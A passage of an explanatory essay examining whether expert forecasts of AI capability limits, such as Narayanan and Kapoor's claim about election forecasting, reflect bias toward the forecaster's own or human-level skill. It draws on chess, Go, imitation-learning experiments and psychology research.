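# Whether expert forecasts of AI capability limits are biased toward the forecaster's own abilities

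## What it means to say that AI will stop at a certain level

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

Experts in many fields predict that AI will level off, often near the ability of the best people in the field and sometimes near the expert's own. This may be justified, since some tasks leave little room to improve on skilled human performance. But people may also mistake the limit of their own skill, or of human skill in general, for the limit of what is possible. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress than they do, asks, "Why place the limit of possibility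 right at the limit of your observation?" Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the forecast rules out and which bias the critic means.

### The four parts of a capability limit

A capability limit is a level of performance on a stated task that someone forecasts AI will never exceed, or will not exceed by a stated date. To check such a forecast, we need to know the task, the measure of performance, the level on that measure, and the date. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast provides roughly one of these in full and another in part.

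Their task is fairly clear. In other fields it is easy to confuse a task with a test of it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, points out that an AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. A task also includes the information available to whoever performs it. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, insist that statements about what nobody can predict are "entirely conditional on information sets". An election forecaster who gets better polls has a new task, with a new limit on accuracy. The same applies to the opening forecast, which Narayanan and Kapoor base on irreducible error, the error that remains even for the best predictor given the information available. They think trained humans already work close to this limit, and they accept that it moves as data improve.

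They do not specify a measure. The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an election win that happens and a 30% chance to a coup that doesn't. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is their mean, 0.065. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

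*AI forecasting in 2026*, a digest of published analyses, gives Brier scores of 0.081 for elite human forecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on one leaderboard in October 2025. A forecaster would get roughly those scores by always assigning 72% and 68%, respectively, to the outcome that occurred. Because a Brier score squares each error, it cannot show whether someone underrated or overrated AI. That requires the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome.

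A chess player's Elo rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points in their games, and one rated 400 above about 91%. The best possible Brier score is 0, but Elo ratings have no maximum, so a plateau in Elo ratings doesn't mean the same thing as a plateau in Brier scores.

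The level in the opening forecast is "trained humans", in teams, with tools, plus whatever margin "meaningfully" stands for. This level moves too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to get better by using AI, so machines could improve a great deal without breaking the limit, provided that the people using them keep up. People who agree on every number could also disagree about whether a margin is meaningful. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* revisits an older study of American football, in which prediction markets beat a simple statistical model by about 3%. That was half as large as the gain from adding the two teams' win-loss records to an even simpler model, though 3% sounds negligible on its own.

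Narayanan and Kapoor do not give a date in the sentence. Elsewhere in the essay they write that they do not claim AI progress will stop at the end of the period they describe, and that they do not know what comes after it. The forecast therefore probably covers the coming decades, but a reader who sees only that sentence could easily take it to mean "never".

### Never, not yet, slower, or off the scale

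Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, said in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that even a superintelligence couldn't predict a match between two top sports teams much better than a crude rule, such as giving the top seed a 60% chance. He thinks most things worth predicting are like that. But he adds in a footnote that all bets may be off for a real superintelligence, and that he is talking about the next couple of years. This changes his claim from one about the nature of prediction to one about the near future of AI. Different evidence bears on the two claims, because a forecast with a date can be confirmed or refuted when that date arrives, while a claim that AI will never do something can only be refuted.

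Some forecasts say only that AI will not reach a certain level by a certain date, such as 2030. One forum post, for example, is titled *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Such a forecast sets no limit on what AI could eventually do. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports on a panel where most experts doubted that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade. The same experts compared AI's likely importance by 2040 to that of electricity.

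A forecast that progress will slow is about a rate, and often about only one kind of system. *My AI Predictions for 2027* expects large language models to plateau because, it argues, they are good only at "shallow" thinking. Even if that is right, another kind of system could still go past the plateau. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow change in the economy and in society, but they say their timelines do not depend on capabilities reaching a limit. The two areas where they predict a capability limit are forecasting and persuasion.

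Finally, scores can stop rising because the test cannot measure any further improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Everybody gets 100% on questions like that, including a forecaster twice as good as today's best. The human median, by contrast, is a reference point on the scale, and a system can pass it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were about level with elite forecasters on its benchmark, but that this did not exhaust the test.

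### What the charge of bias can mean

Someone who calls a predicted limit biased may mean that it is close to the forecaster's own measured skill (a limit at one's own level) or that it is close to the best known human performance, whoever makes the forecast (a limit at the human level). Others object to the timing of forecasts, saying that people expect AI to take longer to master their own field than other fields.

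These can differ, as three invented forecasters show. Suppose that one year the best chess program has an Elo rating of 1,200 and the world champion has 2,800.

- A weak club player, rated 1,400, predicts that programs will never get past 1,500. That is her own level, near enough, and nowhere near the champion's. She works as a translator and expects machines to master translation long before they play decent chess.
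- A bookkeeper who has never played predicts that programs will stop at about 2,800, because he supposes that champions have found nearly everything there is to find. His limit sits exactly at the human level. It has nothing to do with his own skill at chess, since he has none, and he thinks bookkeeping will be the first job to go.
- A grandmaster, rated 2,550, predicts that programs will reach 3,500, far above herself and everyone else. But she thinks that chess will be the last thing they master, after translation, bookkeeping and all the rest.

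The grandmaster's lateness needs a correction before anyone holds it against her. Say she gives chess 30 years and other fields 20 on average, while people who don't play give chess 22 and other fields 15. She is 8 years later than they are on chess. But she is 5 years later on everything else as well, which leaves 3 years that are special to chess. Those 3 years are her own-field gap: how much later people place AI's success in their own field than outsiders do, after allowing for how late each forecaster is in general and how hard everyone thinks the field is. (Where a survey asks for levels instead of dates, the gap is in how much lower they place it.)

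If the world chess champion predicts that AI will stop at a rating of 2,800, that is both his own level and the highest human level, so we can't tell which one influenced his forecast. To separate the two, we need forecasters who know chess but are not the best at it.

Only the complaint about putting the limit at the human level applies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. They are computer scientists who, according to Prospect, are known for explaining what AI can and cannot do. They do not forecast elections for a living, so they were not setting the limit at the top of their own ability or defending their own profession. The AI Futures Project makes the complaint that does apply. It grants that some error is irreducible but says it sees no reason to put the limit at the human level.

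### Who makes these forecasts, and what they know

AI researchers know what current methods do and where they fail. Their record of predicting dates is respectable. Six years before ChatGPT's rise, a survey asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged the median answers "just right" overall, though it acknowledged that such scoring is hard and subjective. AI researchers know less about other people's jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. Narayanan's slides compare this with a projection that radiology will grow for decades.

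A domain expert is someone who works in the field whose tasks are in question, such as the radiologist in Hinton's example. Narayanan holds that such people know much more than computer scientists or economists do about the power and limits of AI for their work. This is plausible, but *Human Learning about AI* (2024) notes that the features of a task that predict how well people do on it need not predict how well an AI does. Radiologists learn from years of practice which scans other radiologists find difficult, but an AI may fail on different ones. The same paper cites an experiment in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

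Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they earned the name either by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, or through high accuracy on the public site Good Judgment Open. They know how to turn scattered evidence into a probability, but that skill may not carry over to AI. One objection, raised in the discussion under *The case for AGI by 2030*, is that they earned their title on near-term political questions and don't seem to know much about AI. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions in a 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants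 and covered AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics.

"Expert" in a headline may refer to any mixture of these people. The experts on the *Longitudinal* panel include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Their forecasts are weak evidence of what radiologists or translators expect for themselves.

### Bias or inside knowledge

Self-serving bias is an error in judgement that systematically favours the judge's self-image or interests. A forecast that flatters the forecaster may still be correct, so showing bias requires repeated errors in that direction. Practitioners' forecasts can also differ from everyone else's without bias, because practitioners have inside knowledge of how difficult their field is.

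The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* opens with a podcast exchange about when AI will match top human forecasters. Nate Silver, who made his name forecasting elections, said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Silver may have given the longer estimate because he expects his own trade to hold out. He also knows far more than most people about what makes elections hard to call, which could have led him to the same estimate. Two people's opinions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

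Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' work, is an even harder case. In *Not So Fast*, it disputed the claim that AI had matched superforecasters, because the comparison used forecasts they made in 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The company has a financial interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human data among its caveats.

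## When a limit on performance is real, and where it lies

A proof or measurement can sometimes show that no human or machine can do better than a certain level at a task. We can then check a predicted limit without knowing anything about the person who predicted it. Such evidence exists for several kinds of task, though it often doesn't show how close the best humans have come to the limit.

### Chaos and perfect play

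In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan argues that chaos makes it basically mathematically impossible for a superintelligence to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring today's weather eventually ruins the forecast.

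The formula 4x(1 − x) behaves the same way when it is applied repeatedly, starting with a number x between 0 and 1. If two people start with almost the same number, the gap between their results doubles on average at every step, until it is as large as the numbers themselves. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million can predict about 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Knowing it a thousand times more precisely, to one part in a billion, adds only about ten steps, and a cleverer forecaster with the same measurement cannot predict any further.

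Meteorologists can look for the corresponding limit in weather forecasting without relying on anyone's opinion. They run a weather model from two almost identical starting states and measure how long the two forecasts stay close. The result depends on the atmosphere and the instruments, so it applies to human and machine forecasters alike. But it does not show how close today's forecasts are to the limit. That would require comparing their actual errors with the errors that imperfect measurement alone would cause.

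Narayanan also makes a broader claim, that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction and that "we are pretty much already at those limits". The weather example shows that a precise forecast a year ahead is out of reach, but ten-day forecasts could still have a lot of room to improve, so it doesn't support this claim. Each of the other tasks needs its own measurement, including predicting elections, where irreducible error has to be calculated differently.

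If a game has no chance or hidden information and always ends, we can prove the exact limit on performance by working backwards from the final positions. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one, and drawn otherwise. The result for the opening position is what perfect play achieves. Noughts and crosses is a draw, so no machine will ever beat a careful ten-year-old at it. In 2007 a Canadian team used computers to prove that English draughts is a draw too.

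Chess is also finite, but it has far too many positions for any computer to work through. We know that perfect play exists and is better than the best human play, but we don't know how good it is. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives 2,882 as the highest Elo rating a human had reached. Programs kept improving for about 11 years after they passed the best players.

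Go gives a better idea of how far the limit can lie above the best human. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reports that AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. That October, DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Three games are too few to prove that the May version was better than Ke Jie. But Grace points out that the October version would be his equal even if the May version could win only 11% of games against him. If the May version was already as good as he was, perfect play in Go is at least 360 points above the human champion.

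### Slow experiments and other people's resistance

Some limits are on how fast anyone can learn something. Narayanan's example is medicine, where testing a treatment often requires thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Part of this requirement is statistical. Suppose a drug lowers the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, even a superintelligent researcher would need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups, and would then have to wait five years after the last patient joined.

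Such a researcher could still save time in other ways, such as choosing better drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or finding a blood test that predicts death reliably after six months. To establish a limit on speed, we have to show that no quicker route leads to the same knowledge. Even if we succeed, we will have shown only that a cure will not be proven by a certain date, say 2030, and we still won't know how good the cure could eventually be.

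Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning beyond medicine. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned within hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. But self-driving cars took over two decades, they write, because safety limited how quickly developers could test them in more realistic conditions. They expect similar delays wherever AI must learn from experiments on people or organisations. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because they needed so much data, and a system that learned from less could be ready sooner.

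This reply works well for driving. Teenagers bring years of experience in seeing and moving, but they are real learners who learn to drive much faster than the supposed limit allows. The reply works less well for drug trials, where the delay comes from how long the disease takes, and learning more from each patient doesn't make a tumour return sooner.

Other people can also limit what anyone achieves. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who picks each option at random with equal probability, any player, however intelligent, will on average win as often as they lose. But most people don't pick at random, and a program that detects their habits can beat them. The limit therefore depends on how the opponent plays.

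Persuasion, the other task for which Narayanan and Kapoor predict a limit, is similar. Listeners can ignore a message, take time to think, or ask a friend. Researchers could measure how far this protects them by testing increasingly skilled persuaders on similar audiences and seeing whether the success rate levels off. The same rate might not apply to another audience, or to the same people once they had learned to recognise the method.

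### Whether learning from human examples sets a limit

A language model learns by predicting what people write, which might seem to limit it to the level of the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They started with about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess in 2023, and trained three small language models on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models saw only the written moves and the results, not the rules, a board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

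The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of roughly 1,500, higher than any player in their training data. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

A model can play better than the players it learned from. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the other 60% split evenly among six different blunders. A model that reproduces what players do will find the best move 40% of the time. If the model instead always picks the most common move, it is in effect taking a vote among the players, and it will find the best move every time because each blunder gets only 10% of the votes.

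Language models have a setting, called temperature, that moves them between these two ways of choosing. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as its training suggests. Near 0, it almost always picks the likeliest. Zhang and colleagues proved that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best of its teachers, assuming that every teacher contributes equally in every position. If k teachers would earn average results of R₁ to Rₖ, the imitator earns

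(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

and an average cannot be higher than its highest member. The two successful models did surpass their teachers when the temperature was 0.001. For the model with the lowest cutoff, reducing the temperature from 1 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in the average position, as Stockfish judged it, and by more than 5 in some. This makes sense if a weak player often plays reasonably until a blunder at a key moment.

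The vote works only if the teachers make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games with higher cutoffs. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is something like a 1,500 player with random errors added, but that this doesn't hold between 1,500 and 2,000. That would explain why their third model failed.

A Lichess rating of 1,500 is still an amateur's. The experiment shows that an imitator can beat its teachers, but no model in it came anywhere near the best humans. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

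Later work identified other ways a model can surpass its teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts. In one experiment, every expert had 20% of the facts right and made random mistakes about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

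Real experts often make the same mistakes, and a vote among them then repeats those mistakes. But a model can do better than any one expert if people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer who writes about law and a doctor who writes about medicine can together teach a model that beats the doctor on law and the lawyer on medicine. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can outperform both of two experts in this way only if each supplies more of the examples, on balance, in the areas where they are the better of the two. They also describe a model that combines facts known to different experts. If one expert knows which town a fictional scientist was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the model could work out the scientist's country of birth.

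*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues against the hope that imitating people would keep AI at a human level. It notes that existing language models learn from a vast range of people, and that an AI can use external tools and search through far more possibilities than a person can. These advantages could take an AI that imitates people well past any individual.

Imitation can still impose a real limit in some kinds of training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses methods in which a language model improves by competing against its own earlier outputs, while a fixed set of human examples defines what counts as good. It shows mathematically that one such method only reduces the difference between the model's answers and those examples. Once no difference remains, the method can't improve the model further. This limit follows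 from what the training rewards, so establishing it doesn't require an opinion about human ability.

The limit also disappears when the training rewards something else. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for a strategy game in which players cannot see the whole map. The program played against itself and learned only from whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects first-hand accounts of similar systems and concludes that they discover new knowledge because they reward whatever succeeds, even if no human has tried it.

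Such training requires an easy and reliable way to tell success from failure, which games have but many other tasks lack. Narayanan says in his keynote that AI is still much better at tasks with verifiable answers, and he gives creativity as the clearest example of a task without them. If he is right, current systems will depend on human examples and judgement for longer in such fields. That would be a limit of today's methods that a better way of judging results could remove.

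### The argument against a limit at the human level

The AI Futures Project's case against Narayanan and Kapoor comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A limit on performance exists.
2. It could lie anywhere over a wide range above the best human performance so far.
3. Nothing has pushed human skill up to it.

Therefore, anyone who places the limit at the human level needs a special reason for doing so.

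Both sides accept that limits exist, at least for tasks with irreducible error. Whether a limit could lie anywhere in a wide range depends on the task and how we measure it. Suppose we know only that perfect play in some game lies between 0 and 2,000 Elo points above the human record, with every value equally likely. The chance that it lies within 100 points of the record is then 5%. If we observe something that is 20 times as likely when the limit is that close as when it is not, the chance rises to just over 50%. A wide range therefore makes a nearby limit unlikely at first, but good evidence can outweigh that.

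On many tests, humans already score close to the maximum. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* lists human scores on 17 tests used to measure AI. Qualified adults scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and three volunteers scored 100% on a visual test called VPCT. No AI can score higher than the volunteers, so a limit at the human level is correct for that test. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in reliability. Someone who gets one answer in 200 wrong makes a tenth as many mistakes as someone who gets one in 20 wrong, though their scores are only 4.5 points apart.

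One argument that nothing pushed human skill up to the limit comes from the AI Futures Project, which points out that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nobody's survival depended on getting the best possible Brier score. This argument is convincing for forecasting, chess or chemistry, but much less so for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years.

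Variation in talent also suggests that the world's best performer is unlikely to be exactly at the limit of what a task allows. If skill follows a bell curve, the best person in a village of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people differ.) The best in a city of a million will be about 4.9 above it, and the best of the world's eight billion people about 6.4. These numbers depend on how many people there are and how much they differ, not on what the task allows.

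Human records can flatten out even when a task leaves plenty of room above them, so flattening alone doesn't show that a limit is near. By the same numbers, going from 100 people to a million multiplies the population by 10,000 and adds 2.4 standard deviations to the best performance. Going from a million to eight billion multiplies the population by 8,000 but adds only 1.5. The AI Futures Project believes that talent has a longer tail than a bell curve does, which would make the gaps at the top larger.

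The AI Futures Project argues that earlier observers would have set the limit on forecasting too low if they had placed it at the best performance known at the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study forecasting seriously around 1985 and later identified superforecasters. Then came teams of superforecasters, better ways to combine many people's forecasts, and software for building probability models. An observer using the best known performance as the limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams without software in 2020. The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are making the same mistake with today's record-holders, who are teams with simple automated tools.

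The history shows that the best performance so far is a poor guide to the best possible, but it doesn't show that the present record is also far from the limit. If a limit exists, records must eventually stop improving, and the list of broken records would look much the same just before that happened. The sizes of the improvements would be better evidence. If errors fell by 8 points, then 4, then 2, and the pattern continued, all future improvements would total only 2 more points. The AI Futures Project doesn't give such figures for forecasting. It also concedes that there may not be much room left for improvement in forecasting, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well.

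### How long AI took to cross the human range

If the limit were usually at the human level, AI should usually have stopped improving when it reached that level. AI Impacts and Grace collected dates for several tasks in which AI went from beginner level to the level of the best or most highly trained people. In English draughts, this took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2020). The table below adds chess, Go, the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020), and recognizing objects in photographs (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

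| Task | From beginner to top human level | Afterwards, up to 2020 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | about 11 more years of improvement | AI Impacts |
| Go | more than 30 years | 3 more years of improvement | Grace |
| StarCraft | about 21 years (to high professional level) | about 2 more years, with no end in sight | AI Impacts |
| ImageNet | 3 years (untrained to trained person) | 5 more years, but slower | AI Impacts |

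Progress did not stop at the human level in any of the four. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to world champion level, which supports the AI Futures Project's remark that there is no single human level to stop at.

We can't infer from these cases how often a limit does lie at the human level, however, because a task enters the table only if AI has already crossed the range. Any task where AI got stuck halfway would be missing. Some of the data are also thin. Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so nobody rated them. For ImageNet, the untrained standard comes from five people, who got between 74% and 89% right, and the trained standard comes from the better of two people who had studied the categories. That person got 5.1% of the pictures wrong, and a program in 2015 got 4.5% wrong. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* also notes that people have tested some programs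 only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed a beginner.

More recently, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used scores on technical and scientific tests to place AI models and groups of people on a single scale. On that scale, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. If the trend continues, they will reach the top human performers around October 2027. Most of the human groups had only two to four scores, and the lab removed 8 of the 38 tests because they were easy for people but hard for AI.

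Its follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), brought such tests back and estimated four separate skills. By late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts in the relevant subject. On long practical tasks, such as fixing software, the models were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had scores, and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently.

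The follow-up is better evidence of AI's current abilities than of its eventual limits. It found no sign that the best models were slowing down. But high scores in scientific knowledge mostly reflect broad recall, as the group says, and we would expect a model that learned from many specialists to remember more than any one person.

### Where human skill may be close to the limit

In some fields, people have strong reasons to improve, and competition may have brought their performance near the limit. Financial markets are a plausible case. Competition selects good traders, but it also uses up their opportunities, because trading on a pattern in past prices tends to remove it. The remaining price movements are hard for anyone to predict.

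Chess and Go had centuries of serious competition too, and machines still far surpassed the champions. A Go player can win by playing better than the opponent without being close to perfect. So intense competition in a field is weak evidence of a limit. It becomes much stronger evidence if we can explain how competition removes the room for improvement.

When people decide what counts as a correct answer, their judgement can also set the limit, because an AI that is right where they are wrong loses marks. In PRBench Finance, a test of financial work, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses the agreement between human experts, 0.796, as the score for a committee of them. If experts agree with each other only that often, an AI that scores higher may just have learned the preferences of whoever marked the test.

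People can recognise work that is better than their own. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports thousands of evaluations in which workers judged language models' output on tasks from the labour market. Across all models and tasks, the output was at least minimally sufficient 60% of the time, at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time, and superior to a human worker's 27% of the time. Many of these models were not the best available, so the figures understate what the best could do. Because "superior" was the top grade, the ratings can't show how much further the work could improve, but they do show that human judges don't automatically cap their ratings of AI at the human level.

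Diminishing returns are another reason to expect a limit. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) tracked the error rate of programs that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The rate fell from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within five years, then took roughly another 15 years to reach 0.21%. The author thought that deep learning might be near its limits on MNIST and ImageNet, and that these limits "may easily be human-level".

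Programs had already slightly beaten the best person tested on ImageNet by the time of that guess, and they kept improving until at least 2020. Slower progress can have several causes. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so improvements must eventually shrink even if nothing obstructs them. The current method may also be near its limit when another method would do better. Stronger evidence of a real limit would be several unrelated methods levelling off at the same score, especially if researchers could explain the remaining errors, for instance by finding pictures with wrong labels.

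Narayanan (2026) argues that learning and tools, not biology, limit human performance in the vast majority of tasks. A person from the ancient past, he says, would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better. He sees AI as another tool, so better AI also makes people better. He thinks the race that matters is between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and that people can win it.

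Chess gives his claim some support. According to AI Impacts, the highest human rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. But this also means that the earlier human record was below the limit for humans, and so below the limit for any player. If learning and tools explain most of our performance, then people are still improving, and it would be odd for the limit to be at today's human level. AI as Normal Technology therefore offers a reason to expect that people with AI will keep up with AI alone, but no reason to expect that AI will stop where people are now.

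To keep up, people must also continue to add something the AI lacks. Narayanan expects them to, but gives no measurements of how much they add. In tasks where a person only slows the AI down or overrules its correct answers, the AI would do better alone.

### What a critic still has to show

The argument against limits at the human level is strong enough to shift the burden of proof to anyone who predicts that AI will stop improving near the level of the best humans. They should be able to name what will stop it and explain why people have already come so close to that limit. For elections, Narayanan and Kapoor name irreducible error. This is the right kind of reason, and researchers can estimate whether the error is large enough to keep AI near the human level.

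Other forecasters give no reason for their predictions, but that doesn't show that vanity or self-interest produced them. Someone who followed chess programs from the 1950s to the 1980s saw thirty years of progress without a machine that could beat the world champion. They could have placed the limit at the champion's level based on that record alone, whatever their own skill at chess. To show that a forecaster's own skill affected the forecast, a critic would need evidence about forecasters, such as weak players predicting lower limits than strong players who had seen the same machines.

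## How a forecaster's own skill could shape the limit they predict

A chess player might predict that programs will stop improving near her own level because she would like them to, or because she can't picture play much better than hers. Psychologists call the first kind of error motivated. They have run experiments on both kinds, but the ones below measured how people define skill or how well they judge what an AI can do today, not how they predict AI's limits. Applying the results to those predictions requires a further inference.

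### Defining excellence by one's own strengths

Most people say they are better than average at most things. *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 2002; first published 1989) cites a 1970s survey of a million high school students. Seventy percent of them rated themselves above average in leadership, and 2% rated themselves below average. A quarter put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others.

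One explanation is that people define "a good leader" differently. Ambitious people think leadership takes ambition, and friendly people think it takes friendliness. The 1989 research found no such bias for traits like punctuality, where everyone agrees on what counts. So a majority can rate themselves above average without anyone being wrong, if each of them is above average by their own definition.

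Suppose a translator is unusually good at humour but only average at technical terms, and comes to think of translation as mainly a matter of humour. When she sees a machine fail at jokes, she concludes that it is far from translating well, even if it handles technical terms better than any human. By her definition she is also close to the best human translator, so she sees little difference between a limit at her own level and a limit at the human level. A chess player has much less room to define skill around their own strengths, because an Elo rating doesn't depend on anyone's idea of good chess. If forecasts do go wrong in this way, own-field gaps should be larger in translation or teaching than in chess.

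The translator may define her field this way to feel better about herself, or because her work has taught her to. Drivers in Boston and in the countryside cope with different roads, and each group may sincerely take its own skills for good driving. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, tried to separate the two explanations by threatening people's self-esteem. They gave 24 students either an easy word test, after which they told them they were in the top 15% nationally, or a very hard one, after which they told them they were in the bottom 30%. The students then read about someone who had been married for 25 years, and rated how much characteristics such as being religious or being the youngest child had helped the marriage last. Students who had failed the test rated the characteristics they shared with that person 0.67 standard deviations higher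 than those they didn't share. Among students who had succeeded, the difference was only 0.11, which could easily be chance.

In another of their experiments, half of 32 students expected to play a therapist in front of the others, and the rest expected only to watch. Only the students who expected to play a therapist thought that their own characteristics mattered more to a therapist's success than characteristics they lacked.

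The experiments randomly assigned who failed and who had to perform, so differences in life experience can't easily explain these results. But the crucial comparison was only just significant at the 5% level in both experiments and in a third with 20 students. Such marginal results from small groups often fail to replicate. If these do replicate, people who feel threatened by AI should give the most self-serving definitions of a field, and practitioners who feel safe should show little bias.

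### Changing what counts as human

People can also protect their self-image by changing their view of what makes us human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested this at Stanford. In their main test, according to Stanford's business school, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think AI lacks, such as personality, morality and relationships. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect.

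A profession could react the same way. Once AI can write competent contracts, lawyers might decide that the essence of law is the trust between lawyer and client. If they kept redefining their "real work" as whatever AI couldn't do yet, no advance could disprove a forecast that AI will never do it.

The experiments support only half of this explanation. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report that participants did not come to see logic, language and other traits shared with AI as less essential. A lawyer who reacted like them would put more weight on trust but still count drafting contracts as part of the job. The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use such models every day still feel threatened.

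Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after people saw a language model's answers, they rated the ability to act and the ability to feel as less uniquely human than before. A trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But this change is hard to reconcile with a defensive reaction, because people who wanted to reserve these abilities for humans would be unlikely to rate them as less uniquely human.

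Nothing in these experiments depended on how skilled the participants were. If the AI Effect influences forecasts at all, it would lead people to put limits at the human level, whatever their own ability.

### Protecting income or standing

A radiologist who publicly predicts that AI will soon replace radiologists may find it harder to attract trainees or negotiate a salary. He might therefore predict a low limit in public while privately expecting a higher one. Or he might come to believe in the low limit, because people look harder for flaws in evidence when they dislike the conclusion.

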